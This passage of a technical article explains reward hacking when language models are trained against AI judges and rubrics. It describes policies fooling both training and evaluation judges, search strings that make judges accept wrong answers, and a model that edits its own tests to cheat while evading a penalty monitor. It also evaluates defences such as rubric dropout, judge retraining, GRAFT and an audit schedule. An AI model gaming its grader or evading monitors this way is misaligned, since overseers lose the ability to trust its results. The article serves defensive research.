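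In the medical run with an 8-billion-parameter policy, the two scores rose together at first. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined over the last 360 steps, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. In science, Claude's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. A developer who saw only the training judge's scores would have kept training in both cases.

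Claude isn't an expert, and its scores might be wrong too. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias would shift Claude's whole curve up or down but couldn't make it fall while the other curve rose. A bias that grows as the policy's outputs change could, and they accept that the comparison alone can't rule this out. They also found that answers from late in training consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which supports the fall in Claude's scores.

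A more serious danger is that the policy fools both the judge it is trained against and the stronger judge meant to measure its quality. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Liu and colleagues in which policies did this after training against judges that reason before giving a verdict. The policies' outputs also won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative writing benchmark. Adding judges helps less than it seems to, because their mistakes overlap. Kohli estimates that nine leading models together carry about as much information as two independent judges.

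A second judge is therefore useful for detecting problems. If its score falls while the training judge's rises, something has probably gone wrong. But if both scores rise, the policy may have improved or may have found answers that both judges score too highly.

### Dropping criteria at random

A rubric that stays the same throughout training is easy to exploit, because a shortcut that satisfies one criterion earns the same points at every step. Yang and colleagues therefore remove a different random part of each rubric at each step before computing the reward, always keeping at least three criteria. All the outputs in a group are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. The judge still grades the whole rubric in one call, so the method requires no extra grading.

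Suppose each of ten equally weighted criteria survives with probability one half. One answer does better than its group on a single criterion, by a full point. Another does better by 0.1 points on all ten. With the full rubric both lead by 1 point, and with dropout both lead by 0.5 on average. But the first answer's lead is either 0 or 1, a standard deviation of 0.5, while the second answer's lead stays close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.16. In general, if f is the share of criteria dropped and dₖ is the answer's lead on criterion k, the variance is

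f(1 − f) × (w₁²d₁² + w₂²d₂² + … + wₖ²dₖ²)

Dropout therefore adds the most noise to answers that depend on a single criterion, which should slow the model in learning shortcuts more than in learning broad improvements. The researchers present this only as an intuition.

The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter policy, averaged over steps 400 to 600. "Wrongly credited" is the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini marked as met and Claude marked as not met.

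| Criteria dropped | Medicine: Claude's score | Medicine: wrongly credited | Science: Claude's score | Science: wrongly credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 40.4% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 38.9% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 37.2% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. In science, Claude's score fell by 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. The peaks were similar, so a developer who stopped training at the peak would gain little from dropout. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse result than no dropout, possibly because too few criteria were left to cover what makes an answer good.

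Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, and dropping one copy leaves the others in place. If three criteria cover the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and keeps or drops each group as a whole. At the same dropout rate, it raised Claude's score by a further 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science.

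Most of these figures come from single training runs. The one exception is a 4-billion-parameter policy in medicine, for which Yang and colleagues report that dropping half the criteria raised the score from 23.2% to 26.2%. A second run with the same settings scored 23.1%, which would mean no gain. Differences of one to three points in medicine could therefore be chance. The seven-point gain in science is harder to dismiss as chance, although it too comes from one run.

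Dropout also can't reward a quality that no criterion mentions, and it probably does little against a trick such as self-praise if the trick makes the judge more lenient on every criterion at once.

### Revising the rubric

There is little evidence on whether changing the rubric in response to the policy's outputs works better than changing it at random, though it sounds more promising. Yang and colleagues tested one automatic version, POW3R, which gives more weight to the criteria on which a group's outputs differ most. In medicine, it scored 27.0%, below the 28.2% for an unchanged rubric, and the judge wrongly credited 42.2% of criteria. POW3R may add weight to criteria that the policy has just learned to exploit in some outputs. This result comes from a single run without the smoothing that POW3R normally applies to its weights.

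Another method, RIFL, adds criteria that penalise known kinds of failure. These criteria stay the same throughout training, so they don't cover new kinds of failure that appear later. An expert who reads the latest outputs could add criteria for those. For instance, a credit officer who notices that the model has started putting the conclusion of its memos on page four could add a criterion requiring it in the first paragraph.

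Each addition to the rubric needs testing, because a judge may apply it badly. In *RubricHub*, criteria that penalised faults made the trained model worse because the judge applied them badly. Scores from before and after a revision aren't comparable, so the developer has to regrade some older outputs with the new rubric to see whether the model is still improving. None of these experiments had experts revise a rubric during a training run.

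### Retraining the judge on exploits

If the judge is at fault, the developer can retrain it on outputs it wrongly accepted, labelled as wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe a test of this by Li, Wu and Liu, who first searched for short strings that made judges accept wrong answers. The strings worked more than 90% of the time for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and question set. Policies also found similar tricks on their own. In training against a judge that gave only pass or fail verdicts on competition mathematics, 5 of 10 runs collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty outputs.

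The researchers then retrained the judge on the strings they had found and repeated the runs. The average number of false accepts per run fell from 655 to 42, and the retrained judge prevented all eight collapses that false accepts had caused across two sets of questions. The median fell less, from 168 to 40, because a few runs with very many false accepts had raised the average before retraining.

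But a new search against the retrained judges found other strings that still fooled them between 8.75% and 31% of the time. That is far below the earlier 90%, but one reliable trick is enough for a policy to exploit the judge. A developer would have to repeat the search and retraining as the policy changes, and measure each new judge's errors on fresh labels. The training runs also used only one pairing of policy and judge.

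### Penalties and the hacks they miss

Developers can also run a separate monitor alongside the grader to flag signs of hacking, and penalise every output it flags. This removes the flagged hack but can reinforce others more strongly. Suppose four of eight attempts at a programming task score 1. Two replace the test with one that always passes, one removes a rule from the test, and one solves the problem honestly. Under GRPO, each of these four gets an advantage of +1.00. If the monitor recognises only replaced tests, and the penalty lowers those two scores to 0, the advantage of both the missed hack and the honest solution rises to +1.73.

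*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a number game. The policy, Qwen3-8B, had to use each of the given numbers once in an expression that equalled a target value. It returned both its solution and the function that tested it, so it could cheat by changing the test. The monitor caught every output that replaced the test with a trivial one and missed all other hacks. When trained with a penalty for the outputs the monitor caught, the policy never used a trivial test, but in about 26% of its attempts it removed the test's rule against reusing numbers. A developer checking the result with the same monitor would have found no hacking.

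Their alternative, called GRAFT, uses the monitor to decide where the model stores what it learns, without changing any rewards. The researchers freeze the original model and add two sets of new neurons, one to keep and one to remove. An output that the monitor doesn't flag updates both sets. A flagged output updates only the removable set, at double strength. Meanwhile, the model also trains on other programming problems with the removable set switched off, so that the model still works without that set. After training, the developer deletes the removable set.

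During training, the complete model used trivial tests in up to 38% of its attempts. After the deletion, hacking of every kind was close to zero. On a version of the game that doesn't allow cheating, the model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than at the start. Deleting a set of neurons isn't enough by itself. When the researchers ignored the monitor and let every output update both sets, the model still hacked in about 22% of attempts after the deletion.

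Hacks that the monitor couldn't detect never became common in these runs. One likely reason is that the complete model already earned full reward with trivial tests, so another hack offered no advantage. In six toy tasks with a much smaller model, however, some policies kept using undetectable hacks during training, and GRAFT still reduced them more than any other method did. The removable neurons may absorb what different hacks have in common, but the evidence for this is weak.

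GRAFT could suit expert labels, because it doesn't require a complete list of the bad outputs. Ward and colleagues tested a version of it for supervised fine-tuning, where Qwen3-32B imitated recorded attempts at coding tasks. Half of the attempts were hacks, and only a fifth of those had labels. When explicitly prompted to cheat on 99 new tasks, the trained model never did, whereas the untrained model cheated on about 30%. Without such a prompt, most methods rarely produced hacks, and GRAFT had no clear advantage. The labelled hacks were chosen at random, but experts would tend to catch the obvious ones, which might make the subtle ones harder to remove.

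The method has other weaknesses. If the complete model starts to hack in every attempt, training has no honest solutions to reinforce. Some useful skills may end up in the neurons the developer deletes, and hacks that differ too much from the flagged ones may remain. The researchers also chose tasks where penalties were known to backfire, so they can't estimate how often penalties backfire in ordinary training. For reinforcement learning, they used simple rules as monitors and didn't test a language model in that role.

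Adding a criterion to a rubric or retraining a judge carries the same risk as adding a penalty, because each removes the reward for one trick but not for others. With any of these methods, developers should keep at least one check out of training so they can detect any trick that replaces the old one.

### An example of an audit schedule

The following example schedule is for the bank that trains a model to write credit memos. It assumes a run of 600 steps, and the limits are invented. A real bank would set them according to what a bad memo costs.

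| When | Check | What stops training |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first step | Two credit officers label 60 accepted and 20 rejected memos by the starting policy | 5 or more of the accepted memos are bad, in which case training doesn't begin |
| Every 20 steps | A second judge, which never affects the reward, grades 200 memos | Nothing directly, but the officers audit at once if its average falls three times in a row while the grader's rises |
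| Every 50 steps, and after an alarm | The officers label 60 accepted and 20 rejected memos, chosen at random from the last ten steps | 7 or more of the accepted memos are bad, or 3 bad ones passed because of the same trick |
| Throughout | Software searches the logs for attempts to read the expected answers or alter the grader | One confirmed attempt |

The 20 rejected memos help estimate the policy's true accuracy, but they aren't used to decide when to stop training, because the share of rejected memos that are good naturally rises as the policy improves. The limit of three memos with the same trick is low because the policy can learn to repeat a trick, whereas three unrelated mistakes may be chance.

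Suppose 3% of accepted memos are bad at the start. If that share stays the same, an audit finds seven or more bad memos in 60 only about 0.2% of the time, so the 12 audits during training together have less than a 3% chance of stopping the run by mistake. If the share has risen to 20%, one audit stops training 97% of the time. At ten minutes per label, each audit takes about 27 hours of the officers' time, and all 13 take about 350 hours.

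When a limit is reached, the developer goes back to the last saved policy that passed an audit, since later versions may already have learned to exploit the grader. The developer then repairs the grader, has the officers label new memos to measure its errors, and uses a strong model to attack it again before training resumes.

The schedule is much worse at catching slow drift. If 10% of accepted memos are bad, more than three times the starting share, a single audit reaches the limit of seven only about 39% of the time. A bank that couldn't tolerate such a rise would have to label more memos in each audit.
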